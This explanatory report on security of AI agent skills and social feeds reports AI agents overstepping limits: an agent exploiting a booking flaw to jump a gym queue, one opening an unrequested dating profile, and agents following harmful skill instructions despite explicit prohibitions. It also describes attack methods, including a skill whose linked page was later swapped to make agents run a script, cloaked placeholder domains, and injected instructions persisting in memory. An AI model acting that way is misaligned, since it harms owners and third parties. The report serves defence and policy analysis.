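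Smaller collections often have people who decide what to include. AIR submitted its test skill, brand-landingpage, to one of these collections, which held 156 skills. The skill offered to build a web page with Stitch, Google's design tool, and was accepted after a few days. The collection had about 36,000 stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like. Because the stars belonged to the whole collection, the new skill looked popular before anyone had used it.

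The skill directed agents to AIR's own site for set-up instructions, and the site's address looked like it belonged to Google's product. At first the link led to the real documentation, and the scanners from Cisco, NVIDIA and skills.sh all passed the skill. AIR aimed its Instagram advertisement at marketers, salespeople and designers. After enough people had installed the skill, AIR changed the page so that agents would download and run a script that only sent AIR the owner's email address.

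In September, Hoppe traced the submission and its review through the public record on GitHub (*Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, 2026). Hoppe points out that every instruction in the file would be sensible in an honest skill for a new tool. Only the address was wrong, so a reviewer had to know where Google hosts Stitch to catch it. The file was still online on 23 September, three months after AIR published its report.

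| Claim about the test | What supports it |
|---|---|
| The collection accepted the skill, and its files contain no malicious code | Hoppe checked the record on GitHub |
| The scanners examine only the submitted files | Others have demonstrated this independently, according to The Hacker News |
| Every scanner that AIR tried passed the skill | AIR's word, though it fits how the scanners work |
| The skill reached about 26,000 agents, some on corporate accounts | AIR's word alone |
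| AIR could have taken full control of all of them | AIR's word alone |

AIR counted the agents from the email addresses that the script sent back, which outsiders can't check. AIR was about to launch its own skill marketplace, so it had a commercial reason to publish a large number. The claim of full control is probably too strong, because an attacker could have done only what each agent had permission to do, and some agents may have had little access. But the method would still have worked if the true number were 2,000.

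### Content that changes after a check

A review of a skill's files doesn't cover anything the agent fetches later. Following the links during the review would not have caught AIR's skill, because the linked page was harmless at the time. ClawHub's daily scans would probably also miss a later change to the page, since they examine the skill's files, which stay the same. Attackers have used the same delay in real campaigns, including the Paperclip copies on skills.sh.

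The danger can also come from an address the author never meant anyone to visit. Ahmed (2026), in *Placeholder Domains Used by 349 AI Agent Skills Found Redirecting to Scams*, reports that Manifold Security found made-up web addresses used as examples in 349 skills and about 359,000 files on GitHub. Some of these addresses now lead to scams. The redirects are cloaked, so only some visitors get them. Manifold observed them on Macs, and a scanner that opens the link from another kind of computer might detect nothing wrong.

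A registry could refuse skills that depend on outside instructions and require authors to include their documentation in the skill's folder. This would close most of the gap in the checks, but about one in eight published skills relies on outside instructions, so the rule would exclude many legitimate skills.

### Pinning

Pinning means fixing an add-on to one reviewed version. A marketplace records an identifier for the version its reviewers approved, and the agent's software should install only that version. If the author, or someone who has stolen the author's account, publishes a malicious update, users who pinned the add-on keep the old version. They also don't get security fixes until someone reviews the version that contains them.

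In Claude Code, skills can come in plugins, which are packages that may also contain commands and scripts. According to Red Hat (2026), anyone who reinstalls an unpinned plugin gets whatever is in the author's repository at that moment. A malicious change therefore reaches everyone who installs the plugin until somebody removes the change.

Pinning also depends on the agent's software checking what it has installed. In September 2026, AIR disclosed that four coding agents (Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI) did not verify that a pinned plugin was the reviewed version. According to *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026), an attacker needed control of the plugin's repository, but the victim did not have to click on anything. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) reports that Anthropic fixed Claude Code in version 2.1.179 and OpenAI fixed Codex in version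 0.146.0. Microsoft had no fix for Copilot when AIR published, and Google deprecated Gemini CLI instead of repairing it.

Even a working pin would not have stopped AIR's June skill.

### What the person installing a skill can tell

Reading a skill before installing it is useful because very few of the malicious skills in VirusTotal's October analysis hid their instructions from a person reading the file. But OWASP cites a study of 98,380 skills in which 73.2 per cent of the confirmed malicious ones had features hidden from the user. The two findings seem to measure different things, since a feature missing from a skill's description can still be visible in its scripts. Many owners can't read those scripts.

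Most people probably judge a skill by its description, download count and scan result. Download counts were misleading at the height of ClawHavoc, when five of the seven most-downloaded skills on ClawHub were malware, according to OWASP. OpenClaw itself tells users that a clean scan doesn't mean a skill is safe.

The owner also approves much more than the text on the page. In Red Hat's example, a skill uses a command, which runs a script, which connects to an outside service. The owner agreed to install the skill but did not approve any of these steps separately.

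Trail of Bits advises organisations to choose a set of trusted skills for their staff, and to avoid ClawHub and skills.sh for agents that do sensitive work. This is sound advice, but it depends on the judgement of the people choosing, and the collection that accepted AIR's skill also had a review process. Hoppe goes further and recommends that people write their own skills, so they don't have to trust an unknown author. A skill for a simple task may need only a page of text.

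### Whether the model refuses

If a malicious skill passes every earlier check, the model may still refuse to follow it. Schmotz and colleagues tested this in February 2026 by adding harmful instructions to otherwise useful skills and giving agents ordinary jobs that required those skills, in 202 combinations. Some instructions were plainly harmful, such as deleting the owner's files or encrypting them for ransom. Others could be legitimate or harmful, such as uploading a backup to an outside server.

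Claude Haiku 4.5 carried out the plainly harmful instructions in 8.5 per cent of trials, Claude Opus 4.5 in 15.9 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 18.3 per cent. Gemini 3 Flash did so in 62.2 per cent and GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini in 68.3 per cent. Haiku is the smallest Claude model in the test, so a bigger model was not necessarily safer.

Agents followed the ambiguous instructions more often, in 41 to 79 per cent of trials. Following them isn't always a failure, since some owners want automatic backups. The researchers therefore repeated the test with a rule in the system prompt that either allowed or prohibited the action. Across three models, prohibiting it cut the average rate from 46.8 to 26.1 per cent, so the agents still broke an explicit rule about a quarter of the time. Allowing the action also lowered the rate slightly, to 43.1 per cent, when it should have raised it. The models seem to have become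 a little more cautious whenever security was mentioned, instead of working out what the owner had authorised.

Harmful code in a separate script succeeded more often than harmful instructions in SKILL.md, partly because the models often ran the script without reading it first. The success rate was 9 percentage points higher for plainly harmful actions and 18 points higher for ambiguous ones. (The paper's text describes an average increase of more than 30 points, which doesn't match its own figures.)

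*Malicious Skill Files and the Agent Plugins Supply Chain* (2026) reports a larger test from August, in which Yang and colleagues tried 2,826 harmful skill files on two coding agents. The attacks succeeded in about 96 per cent of cases on Gemini CLI and in 72 to 74 per cent on Qwen Code. These rates are higher than most of the February rates, but the files and agents were different, so the difference doesn't show that models are getting worse.

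Both tests predate the models of autumn 2026, which follow hostile instructions in web pages and other outside content much less often than earlier models did. It isn't clear how much this improvement carries over to skills. Schmotz and colleagues point out that many defences look for instructions where there should be only data, which doesn't help with skills. A newer model may well detect a ransomware attack wherever it appears. An upload to an unfamiliar server is harder to judge, because the model would need information about which servers the owner trusts.

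### Signing, provenance and declared permissions

OWASP recommends several controls that skill registries mostly lack. Its list is at version 0.5 and gives advice, not test results. It also isn't independent support for AIR's claims, because OWASP's *Interactive Risk Assessment Tool* names Niv Hoffman, who co-wrote AIR's reports, as one of the project's leaders.

The first is signing, in which a publisher signs each skill with a secret key and the agent's software checks the signature with a matching public key. OWASP wants agents to reject unsigned skills. This would hinder someone who took over a publisher's account without getting the key. It could also expose copies of well-known skills, if the software knew which key belonged to the real author. It would not have stopped ClawHavoc, whose publishers could have signed their own malware.

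Provenance records show who published a skill and from which source code. OWASP also proposes a transparency log, a public record of every publication, update and deletion, similar to the existing logs for website certificates. The log wouldn't show whether a skill is malicious, but after an attack it would show when the skill changed and which versions were affected, so owners would know whether they had installed one of them.

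Declared permissions would list what a skill needs, such as one folder or one website, and the agent's software would block everything else. A reviewer could then ask why a weather skill needed access to email, and a scanner could compare the list with what the scripts do. The current standard's "allowed-tools" field doesn't do this. Li and colleagues say ChatGPT plugins were the only widely used add-ons for language models with such a binding list. They argue that without one, nobody can judge whether a sandbox is strict enough, because the skill's developer never had to state what it needs.

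Permissions would have to be quite specific to help against some of the malicious skills already found. VirusTotal's October analysis included a sales email skill that secretly copied every message to an outside address. It needed permission to send email, but so does an honest skill that does the same job. Only a rule about who may receive the messages would distinguish the two.

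## What limits the damage when an agent is deceived?

Removing access that an agent doesn't need is the most dependable protection, because it still works after a hostile post has fooled the model. Training and filters make attacks fail more often, but attackers who adapt to them still get through. Sandboxes protect the owner's computer but not the accounts connected to the agent, and confirmation prompts help only if the owner reads them.

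Defences that limit damage assume that some attacks will succeed. OpenClaw's security guidance advises owners to decide first who can talk to the agent, then where it may act, and only then to think about the model. It tells them to "assume the model can be manipulated" and to set up the agent so that a manipulated model can do little harm.

### Training and filters

Training teaches a model to ignore injected instructions, but *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) warns that a model trained on attacks that fooled its predecessor may still fall for unfamiliar ones, even in the same kind of task. Google therefore trained Gemini on a much wider range of attacks and situations, and reports that the protection carried over better.

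Training a model to resist injection can also make it less useful. *PromptArmor* (2025), a paper about a filter of that name, left training-based defences such as SecAlign out of its comparison because models trained this way had become worse at following instructions. They did badly on AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tasks, even when nobody was attacking them.

An input filter checks outside text before the model acts on it and blocks or removes anything that looks like an attack. Anthropic's filter greatly reduced successful attacks in its coding tests, but blocking a message also removes any useful information in it. In *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a model under attack completed 61 per cent of its tasks with no defence and only 32 per cent with an injection detector.

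Two simpler measures did not have this drawback. The same model completed 70 per cent of its tasks when the software repeated the owner's request, and 66 per cent when the software marked outside text. OpenClaw also marks outside text and labels its source. However, the Gemini paper points out that researchers generally designed such measures against fixed lists of attacks, and that a skilled attacker can adapt to the measures.

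*The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025) reported that attackers fully or substantially broke 12 well-known defences by adapting to each one. The paper attributes this to the common practice of testing new defences against old attacks.

The problem remains a year later. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (November 2026) found that models resisted fewer attacks as the attacking model got stronger. The strongest attacker was Gemini 4 Argon. An unchanged defence may therefore become weaker over time as attackers get access to better models.

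Filters are still worth having on a social feed because many hostile posts on Moltbook are crude or copied, and attackers often can't tell why a post failed. But a filter alone doesn't make it safe for an owner to connect a bank account to an agent.

Checking an agent's output can be more reliable than checking its input. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defensive set-ups with more than 20,000 attacks designed to make a model reveal secrets. Every set-up that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only one that leaked nothing, across 15,000 attacks, used ordinary code to check each reply before delivering it.

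This result probably depends on the kind of secret. A program can search a reply for a known password, but it can't easily recognise a private medical detail that nobody listed in advance. Checking replies also doesn't stop an agent from deleting files or making a payment.

### Keeping strangers' text away from decisions

Another approach is to give strangers' text to a model that has no power to act on it. OpenClaw recommends using a separate reader agent, without tools, to summarise untrusted content for the main agent. If a post contains an instruction to send an email, the reader agent can't follow it because it has no email tool. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, similarly receives summaries of web search results instead of the raw text.

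The summary is the weak point because a deceived reader can include the attacker's instruction in it, and the main agent may then follow that instruction. Zha and Wang found that hostile messages can survive summarising and paraphrasing. The developer can reduce this risk by restricting what the reader may return, for example to a date, a number or a choice from a fixed list. This works for finding the date of an event, but not for summarising a discussion.

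CaMeL is a stricter design that fixes the agent's plan before the agent reads anything from a stranger. Suppose an owner asks for a summary of today's gardening posts, to be emailed to the owner's sister:

1. A planning model receives the owner's request and a list of tools, but no posts. It writes a short program that fetches the posts, has them summarised, looks up the sister's address and sends the email.
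2. Ordinary software runs the program. It gives the posts to a second model, which has no tools and returns only a summary.
3. The software records where each piece of data came from. The summary came from strangers, and the address came from the owner's contacts.
4. Before each action, the software checks these records against fixed rules. One rule might be that an email address must come from the owner or the owner's contacts, and never from a post.

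A request in a post for the owner's private mail can't add a step to this program, because the planning model never reads the post. The post can still distort the summary the sister receives.

*AutoDojo* (2026) tested CaMeL and a related design, DRIFT, on several models. Attacks rarely succeeded against either, but the agents also completed fewer tasks. Even without an attack, several combinations of model and defence completed fewer than half of their tasks.

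This is difficult partly because the planning model has to write instructions for handling a tool's output before seeing any. An ordinary agent can look at the output first and work out its structure. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several agents working together, found that developers had to document every tool's output format to get reasonable results. The paper describes this as a modest, one-time job. That seems fair for a company with a fixed set of tools, but less so for an OpenClaw owner who adds a new skill every week.

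A fixed plan is also less suited to requests like "deal with my inbox," where the owner wants the agent to read the messages before deciding what to do. CaMeL can support this only if the plan already covers the likely cases, such as accepting an invitation or filing a receipt. It also can't control strangers' agents on a public network, which may have no such protection.

### Least privilege and the Rule of Two

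Least privilege means giving a program only the access its task needs. OpenClaw tells owners to start with the smallest access that works and add more as they gain confidence. For agents that handle untrusted content, it recommends turning off the tools that change the agent's settings or create scheduled jobs, because the effects of those tools outlast the conversation.

Zha and Wang tested how permissions affected a self-spreading attack on one agent framework. When the agent couldn't send messages, the attack persisted on that agent but didn't spread. When the agent could send messages but not write files, the attack spread but didn't persist. Removing both abilities prevented the attack from spreading or persisting, but also kept the agent from doing its normal work.

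Restricting an agent's access limits the damage when the agent is deceived, but it also makes the agent less useful. The researcher Shea-Blymyer told Fortune (2026) that more access makes these systems "more fun and interesting" and also more dangerous.

Meta's Rule of Two helps an owner decide what to give up. For an unsupervised agent, its limit of two out of three properties leaves these possibilities:

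- It reads the feed and the owner's private files, but can only report to the owner.
- It reads the feed and posts there, but has no private data and no access to accounts that matter.
- It handles private data and acts for the owner, but reads nothing written by strangers. This rules out the feed and most email.

An agent that follows the rule can still give its owner false information or pass a hostile post on to other agents. Persistent memory can also defeat the rule if an owner applies the rule one session at a time. An agent might read the feed on Monday without any ability to act, and save a note. On Tuesday, with access to the owner's email, it might read that note, which now looks like its own work.

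An agent allowed to send email for its owner can also send it for an attacker, because the permission doesn't depend on who prompted the action. Narrower permissions, such as a list of approved recipients or a spending limit, reduce what an attacker gains by deceiving the agent.

### Sandboxes

A sandbox restricts the programs an agent runs, so a harmful command can reach less of the owner's computer. OpenClaw normally uses a container, which gives a program its own files and network settings. According to OpenClaw's *Docker backend*, the container has no network connection by default and can't change its own system files. OpenClaw's *Sandboxing* adds that the agent's tools use a separate work folder, and that commands don't automatically receive the keys available to OpenClaw's main program. A malicious script would therefore have little to steal and no direct way to send it out.

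These restrictions also stop legitimate skills from working. Without network access, a skill can't check the weather online and a browser can't run in the sandbox. The agent also can't install new software packages. The owner can allow network access and supply the necessary keys, but a malicious skill can exploit each exception too.

When OpenClaw 2.0 came out in August 2026, its sandbox was still off unless the owner enabled it, as TechSpot noted. Franzen (2026), in *OpenClaw 2.0 is here, ushering in the era of 'multiplayer' AI coding*, reported that the release had stronger sandboxing and increasingly answered concerns about isolation, "but not necessarily by default". The release also made OpenClaw easier to install, so it probably reached more people unfamiliar with sandboxing.

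Version 2.0 did improve other protections. TechSpot reports that when it asks the owner for passwords or keys, it hides them from the chat history and the model, so a deceived model can't repeat them. The release also lets owners restrict the agent's file access to its workspace.

Another new feature, shared sessions, lets several people work with the same agent. It has settings for who may read or take part, but the developers say these are not a security boundary, according to Help Net Security's *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite*. An owner who needs to keep two people's data apart should therefore give each a separate installation.

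Turning on the sandbox may not be enough either. One OpenClaw setting isolates group chats and channels but leaves the main conversation running directly on the owner's computer. In the January version that Zhang and colleagues tested, Moltbook check-ins ran in that main conversation, so with this setting the agent would read strangers' posts outside the sandbox. Another setting avoids this by sandboxing every session.

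Some alternatives isolate the agent as part of installation, so the owner doesn't have to find the right setting. NanoClaw, a smaller program by the software engineer Gavriel Cohen, runs every agent in its own Linux container, according to VentureBeat. NVIDIA's *Nemotron Labs* describes NemoClaw, which installs OpenClaw with an isolated environment called OpenShell in one step.

A sandbox does not protect accounts that the owner has connected to the agent. OpenClaw's main program runs outside the sandbox container, and the owner can allow particular tools to run outside it too.

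### Asking the owner first

An agent can also ask its owner before doing something risky, which gives the owner a chance to notice that it is about to pay a stranger or forward private mail. Asking can also catch bad decisions that no attacker caused. TechSpot describes an Australian owner who asked an OpenClaw agent to book a gym class. The agent found a flaw in the booking software and used it to jump the queue.

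A security company's ratings suggest that asking owners to confirm an agent's actions has some value. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes a flaw that let other browser extensions make Anthropic's Claude for Chrome read an owner's email, documents and calendar. Manifold Security, which found the flaw, rated it high severity in the normal mode and critical if the owner had chosen "Act without asking". These ratings are the company's judgement of the risk and don't measure how many attacks an owner would catch.

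People who see too many approval requests tend to approve them without reading them, which is known as approval fatigue. An agent that checks a feed every 30 minutes and asks for one approval each time sends its owner 48 requests a day. If one request in 1,000 is the result of an attack, a hostile one arrives about every three weeks, and few owners would still be reading carefully by then.

Developers know that owners find approval requests annoying. OpenClaw's guidance from before version 2.0 says that commands run without approval by default, and calls this an intentional choice about the user experience. Frequent requests would also keep an agent from working overnight, because it would have to wait for its owner to wake up.

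Fewer and more specific approval requests should work better. An agent could summarise posts freely but ask before making a payment or writing to someone new. The request should show the real recipient and amount, taken from the action itself, because a deceived agent may describe the action misleadingly. Version 2.0 of OpenClaw also cancels a one-time approval if the approved automation changes its behaviour, so an owner's approval of a harmless job doesn't cover later changes to it.

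Even a careful owner can approve an action without understanding all its effects. OpenClaw ties an approval to the exact command and, where possible, to one file, but it can't track everything a program might load while running. OpenClaw recommends a sandbox when the owner needs a firm barrier. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code likewise describes one of the tool's approval checks as "a permission gate, not a sandbox".

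### Controlling what enters memory

All these measures can fail later if an agent saves a stranger's instructions and reads them again when it has more power. The simplest protection is to keep persistent memory away from any agent that reads a feed, but then the agent can't learn which subjects its owner likes unless the owner writes them down for it.

OpenClaw 2.0 has an "Incognito" mode that keeps a conversation out of the normal transcript and automatic memory, according to Help Net Security. But the mode is off by default, and the agent's tools can still write files. An owner can also run the agent in a sandbox with a read-only workspace, which should stop it from changing the memory files there.

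Zha and Wang propose a more selective defence in their May 2026 paper on agent worms. They define the danger as three events in order. An agent writes text influenced by an attacker to a file, later reads that file back into its context window, and then takes a risky action. If the events happen at times t₁, t₂ and t₃, the defence must prevent any sequence in which:

t₁ < t₂ < t₃

An agent may have good reasons to do each of these things on its own, so ordinary permissions don't catch the sequence. The proposed defence interrupts it in four ways:

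1. **Fixed settings.** The agent can't change the files that define its identity and rules while it is running. The owner or administrator updates them separately.
2. **Labelled files.** The software labels any file that a stranger's text may have influenced. It won't load that file into the model's context while the agent can still take risky actions. Ordinary programs can still check or convert the file.
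3. **Approved memories.** New memories go into a separate store that the agent doesn't automatically load. Program code moves one into trusted memory only if it has an allowed format and source, applies to a limited purpose, carries little authority and has an expiry date. The model can suggest a memory but can't approve it.
4. **Reduced powers.** After the agent reads outside text, it can still summarise or classify, but it loses its risky powers. It gets them back when the software clears its context, or when a check outside the model or an explicit approval allows it.

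Zha and Wang prove that these rules stop an attack from completing the sequence. If the text comes from a saved file, the software refuses to load it. If the text comes directly from a post or message, the software blocks the risky action that would follow. The guarantee holds only if no program can bypass the software's control over relevant reads and actions, and the labels stay correct from one session to the next.

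The researchers tested the defence on one framework and report that it blocked every attack they had demonstrated without disrupting legitimate work. They don't give the number of attempts or the share of tasks that still succeeded. The claim about legitimate work is hard to accept for an agent on Moltbook, because sending a message to another agent counts as a risky action. An agent that had just read the feed couldn't reply to a post without an approval or a fresh context.

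The rules for trusted memory are also better at stopping instructions than at stopping false facts. An order to forward email would fail the format check, but a false claim that one brand of headphones is the best might pass if the owner allowed memories about products and accepted the feed as a source. The comment filter that Seo and colleagues tested had a similar gap.

### What an owner can change

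An OpenClaw owner can disconnect accounts, restrict who may message the agent, turn on the sandbox, require approval for commands and read the memory files. Owners can also choose a stronger model, and OpenClaw strongly recommends one for any agent that has tools or reads untrusted content. A built-in security check finds some risky settings and can correct a few automatically. Setting up a separate reader agent takes more skill but doesn't require changes to OpenClaw.

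Only a developer can train the model, build a system like CaMeL into the agent, or make the software track which files a stranger has influenced. Developers also choose the default settings, which may matter more than any advanced feature because many owners will never change them. People who use a finished product such as Muse or Dots have less control over its design than OpenClaw owners do, so their most useful decision is which accounts to connect.

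### A worked example

An OpenClaw agent on its owner's laptop might read Moltbook every 30 minutes, write a daily digest, answer routine email, and tip people who write good posts from a wallet that holds $2,000. If the agent can run commands with the sandbox off and the wallet's key is in a file on the laptop, one successful hostile post could make the agent empty the wallet, publish private mail, or send messages in the owner's name.

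The owner could make the following changes, one at a time:

| Step | Change | Harm it removes | What the owner gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Move the wallet key off the laptop and give the agent a new wallet with $20 | Loss of the other $1,980 | Larger payments, unless the owner adds money |
| 2 | Have a separate agent read Moltbook, with one tool for fetching posts and no memory, and send its digest straight to the owner | Direct control by a post over the agent with mail and money | Automatic tips and replies on Moltbook |
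| 3 | Make the first agent's access to the mailbox read-only | Email sent in the owner's name | Automatic replies, though the agent can still suggest wording |
| 4 | Turn off that agent's web tools | Private mail leaving through those tools | Looking things up while working on email |
| 5 | Run its commands in a sandbox with no network and no access to the owner's files | Theft of files and malware on the laptop | Skills that need the internet or the owner's documents |
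| 6 | Use a wallet service that requires the owner's approval for every payment | Payments that the owner never sees | Payments while the owner is asleep |
| 7 | Make its memory read-only | A hostile email's instructions returning in later sessions | The agent's ability to record new preferences |

Until step 5 is complete, the agent could still send private mail out by running a command, even without its web tools. Step 6 works only if the wallet service enforces the approval, because a deceived agent could ignore a rule that exists only in its instructions. Step 2 fails if the owner pastes the digest into a conversation with the first agent, which would then read the strangers' text.

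The first agent still reads untrusted content after step 2, because anyone can email the owner. It also has access to private data. By step 6 it can no longer communicate with outsiders or spend money without the owner, so it satisfies the Rule of Two. The chat program must also not load images from outside addresses in the agent's messages, since loading them could send private data out. Only the program's developer can guarantee this.

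A hostile post can still put a false claim or a dangerous link in the digest, and a hostile email can influence a suggested reply. The owner has to judge these, just as they would if they read the posts and email without an agent.

Not every owner should take all seven steps. Someone who mainly wants the digest can keep the reader agent and disconnect the mailbox and wallet. Someone who wants automatic email replies loses the main benefit at step 3, but could instead let the agent write only to a short list of known addresses, if the email tool can enforce it. A hostile email could still make the agent send something false or private, but only to addresses on the list.

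## What have platform owners, developers and governments done?

Platform owners and developers have mostly issued advice and rules that leave responsibility with the agent's owner. Meta's terms for Moltbook make owners responsible for everything their agents do. OpenClaw publishes detailed security guidance and removes malicious skills from its registry, but it refers flaws in a skill's code to the skill's author. China has restricted OpenClaw in state offices and banks, while British and American agencies have relied on voluntary guidance.

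### Moltbook's test for machines

When Moltbook opened, it had no way to check that an agent had written a post. Reece Rogers, a journalist at Wired, got in by copying the commands that agents use. Later in February, Moltbook introduced a reversed CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out people instead of programs. Accounts have to solve a lobster-themed maths problem written in garbled text. A language model can read the text almost at once, but a person would probably run out of time.

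Critics quickly pointed out that a person can have a language model solve the puzzle and then post anything they like. Tran notes that a Moltbook "agent" may be genuine, hijacked, scripted by a person or simply a person. Even a perfect test would rule out only the last of these. An attacker's own agent can pass, and so can one hijacked from an honest owner. The danger to other agents is in the text of the post, which the test doesn't examine.

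### Meta's terms

Within a week of buying Moltbook, Meta replaced the site's five short rules with full terms of service. The old rules made agents responsible for what they posted and expected people to monitor them, according to *Meta Updates Moltbook Terms to Make Users Liable for AI Agent Actions*. The new terms give agents no legal standing and make users "solely responsible" for what their agents do or fail to do. AIChief's *Moltbook's New AI Rules* reports that this applies "whether they act autonomously or otherwise" and regardless of intent. One X user wrote that Moltbook had also cancelled every agent's login key, and that owners had to accept the terms and verify themselves to get a new one.

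Read literally, the clause also covers hijacked agents. If a stranger's post makes an agent send out scams, the agent's owner is still responsible to Meta for those scams. The attacker is just as responsible for the account that published the post, but may be much harder to find.

The terms are a contract between Meta and its users, so they don't bind anyone else. Someone who never joined the site but loses money to a Moltbook agent hasn't agreed that only the agent's owner is responsible.

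Users also agree not to treat AI-generated content as a substitute for their own judgement. This is reasonable for a person reading the site, but an agent on a scheduled heartbeat can act on a post before its owner has a chance to judge it.

Removing posts that contain instructions aimed at agents would be the most direct protection. Moltbook's known limits on new accounts and repeated posts mainly target spam. The same X user said the new terms expanded the list of restricted content, but little public information is available about whether Meta looks for prompt injections or how many it removes.

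### OpenClaw's warnings

OpenClaw is more open about the danger. It calls its software "both a product and an experiment" and tells owners that no set-up is perfectly secure. It designed the software for one trusted owner. If several people can message the same agent, any of them can tell it to do anything it has permission to do.

OpenClaw usually takes no action on a report that shows only that prompt injection works. The researcher must also show that the attack bypassed a barrier, such as a login check, an approval rule or the sandbox. This limits how many reports the project must handle about a weakness that every agent has. But if the owner has left the sandbox off and requires no approvals, a hostile post may make the agent send out private files without bypassing any barrier. The project could then treat a serious theft as the expected behaviour of a badly configured agent.

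OpenClaw used to advise owners to think about the model last, but it now calls the choice of model the "first and cheapest layer" of protection. It cites a 2026 contest with 272,000 attacks, which succeeded 0.5 per cent of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The contest counted an attack as successful only if the agent both did the harm and hid it from the user, so the share of attacks that did harm may have been higher. OpenClaw still recommends sandboxes and approvals because attackers who adapt often succeed.

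OpenClaw's *Security* overview is too reassuring for owners whose agents read a public feed. It states that the software "ships with conservative defaults" and that owners who keep them are "in good shape". By default, an ordinary installation accepts direct connections only from the same computer, and most chat channels ignore strangers until the owner approves them. These settings restrict who can contact the agent but not what it fetches itself, such as a Moltbook post, and the sandbox that would limit the damage from a malicious post is off by default.

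It also contrasts with the maintainer's January warning to people who couldn't use a command line. The maintainer, known as Shadow, posted the warning on Discord, where many later users would never see it.

### Who answers for a skill?

The ClawHub registry has rules against most of the tricks attackers have used there. OpenClaw's *Acceptable Usage* bans disguised installation commands, undeclared requests for secret keys, faked download counts, and tools that spend money without clear human approval. ClawHub can block downloads, delete skills and ban publishers without warning. It has used these powers, for example, to ban the accounts behind the five malicious skills that Unit 42 reported.

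These rules allow ClawHub to act, and it scans every skill, but neither the rules nor the scans guarantee that a skill is safe. OpenClaw advises owners to treat skill folders as trusted code, so owners still have to decide whether to trust a skill's author.

Skill authors are responsible for flaws in their own code, and OpenClaw's *Security* page for ClawHub asks researchers to report these flaws to the publisher or the source repository. ClawHub accepts security reports about its own service, including failures in its scanning and moderation. Sending reports to a skill's author makes sense for an honest mistake, because the author knows the code and can repair it. But the policy sets no deadline, so an author who has lost interest could leave the flaw in place. Reporting a skill built to steal passwords to its author would be useless, but ClawHub has a separate process for reporting malicious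 listings.

ClawHub normally discloses flaws in its own service publicly only if there is evidence that they affected real users, for instance by letting malicious content through, or if users need to take action. Users therefore depend on ClawHub to recognise that a flaw has affected them.

### What governments have done

In March 2026, Chinese authorities restricted the use of OpenClaw at government agencies, state-owned companies and banks, but did not ban it nationwide. They were concerned about data leaks, unauthorised deletion of data and energy use. Most other official responses to agents have been only advisory.

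At the same time, local governments in several Chinese technology and manufacturing centres announced support, including subsidies, for businesses built on OpenClaw. The two policies are compatible, because a hijacked agent could do far more damage at a bank than at a start-up testing one on a spare computer. But the subsidies encourage more people to run agents, and the restrictions on state bodies don't protect those people. Microsoft's response has also been mixed. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, compared OpenClaw to a virus in February, but by May the company was testing its own product based on it.

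Britain's main contribution is advice that David C wrote for the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025. It recommends that developers assume outside text can manipulate a model, and use ordinary software to limit what the model can do afterwards. The advice is consistent with the evidence on defences, but it has no legal force and doesn't tell owners how to choose a skill.

In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for public comments on securing AI agents and listed indirect prompt injection among the risks. The request imposes no obligations, and NIST's standards are generally voluntary for private companies unless a law or contract requires them.

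### The dating profile

An agent can also cause trouble without an attacker. Jack Luo, a computer science student, set up an OpenClaw agent to explore what it could do and to join platforms for agents, such as Moltbook. Luo later found that it had created a profile on MoltMatch, an experimental dating site where agents act for people, and was screening possible partners. Luo had not explicitly asked the agent to do this and said the profile did not describe Luo authentically.

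Luo gave the agent a broad task and the access to carry it out, so it seems fair to require Luo to take down the profile and correct any false impression it gave. But MoltMatch could have prevented the problem with less effort by asking Luo to confirm the profile before publishing it. OpenClaw could have done the same by requiring approval before an agent opens an account in its owner's name.

The case for having the site check profiles is stronger when a profile affects someone who has no agent. The news agency AFP found at least one prominent MoltMatch profile that used photos of a Malaysian model without her consent, and she could not have prevented this by changing settings on her own software.

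If an attacker had used a post on Moltbook to make Luo's agent create the profile and ask its matches for money, the attacker would be mainly to blame, but the victims would see only Luo's name. As Tran points out, a hijacked agent keeps all the permissions its owner gave it, so the messages would come from a real account with real personal details.

Luo would need evidence that the agent had been hijacked. OpenClaw saves a transcript of each session on the owner's computer, which might show that the agent read the post just before it acted. But if the post had entered the agent's persistent memory, the relevant transcript might be from weeks earlier. A transcript would also be weak proof on its own, because an owner who had ordered the scam could edit the file and blame a stranger.

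### Where should the duty lie?

The case for making owners responsible is that they choose the agent, decide what it can access and benefit from its work. They are also usually easier to find than an attacker. If they didn't have to pay for the harm, they would have less reason to disconnect accounts the agent doesn't need. The strongest objection is that most owners can't judge the risk. Someone who signs up for Muse on Instagram can't inspect the model or test it against prompt injection, and even an expert can't make it immune.

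Developers know more than owners and can protect all of them at once by changing a default setting. Their strongest defence is that nobody knows how to prevent prompt injection completely, so it would be unfair to hold them liable for every successful attack. That is a good argument about the model, but it is a poor reason for OpenClaw to leave its existing sandbox off by default. OpenClaw could also argue that it gives its software away and that owners are free to change it, but this defence is weaker now that the project is no longer one programmer's experiment. It has a foundation with OpenAI as a major donor, and OpenAI has also provided a security tool to strengthen the software.

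Platforms can see patterns that no single agent owner can, such as one account publishing thousands of commands, and they can remove a hostile post before most agents fetch it. But a platform can't know what each agent has permission to do, and a filter strict enough to catch every injection would also remove honest discussions of security. These limits are a reason not to hold platforms liable for every attack they miss, but they don't excuse a platform that ignores reports or, as Moltbook did in January, leaves its database open to anyone who finds the key.

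A registry is more closely connected to the harm, because it distributes the malicious skill and often displays a scan result that people rely on. But registries can't review thousands of new skills by hand, and strict liability could force free registries to close or accept only large publishers. A more practical rule would require registries only to scan skills, remove reported ones quickly and tell everyone who installed them. ClawHub already scans skills, and it quickly removed the five skills Unit 42 reported. Users need to be told because removing a skill from the registry doesn't delete it from their computers.

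Each party can prevent a different part of the harm, so it would be better to divide the duty than to give all of it to the agent's owner, as Moltbook tries to do in its terms. But a victim might then have to pursue four parties who all blame one another. One solution is to let the victim claim from whichever party is easiest to reach, and leave that party to recover a share from the others.

### What existing law settles

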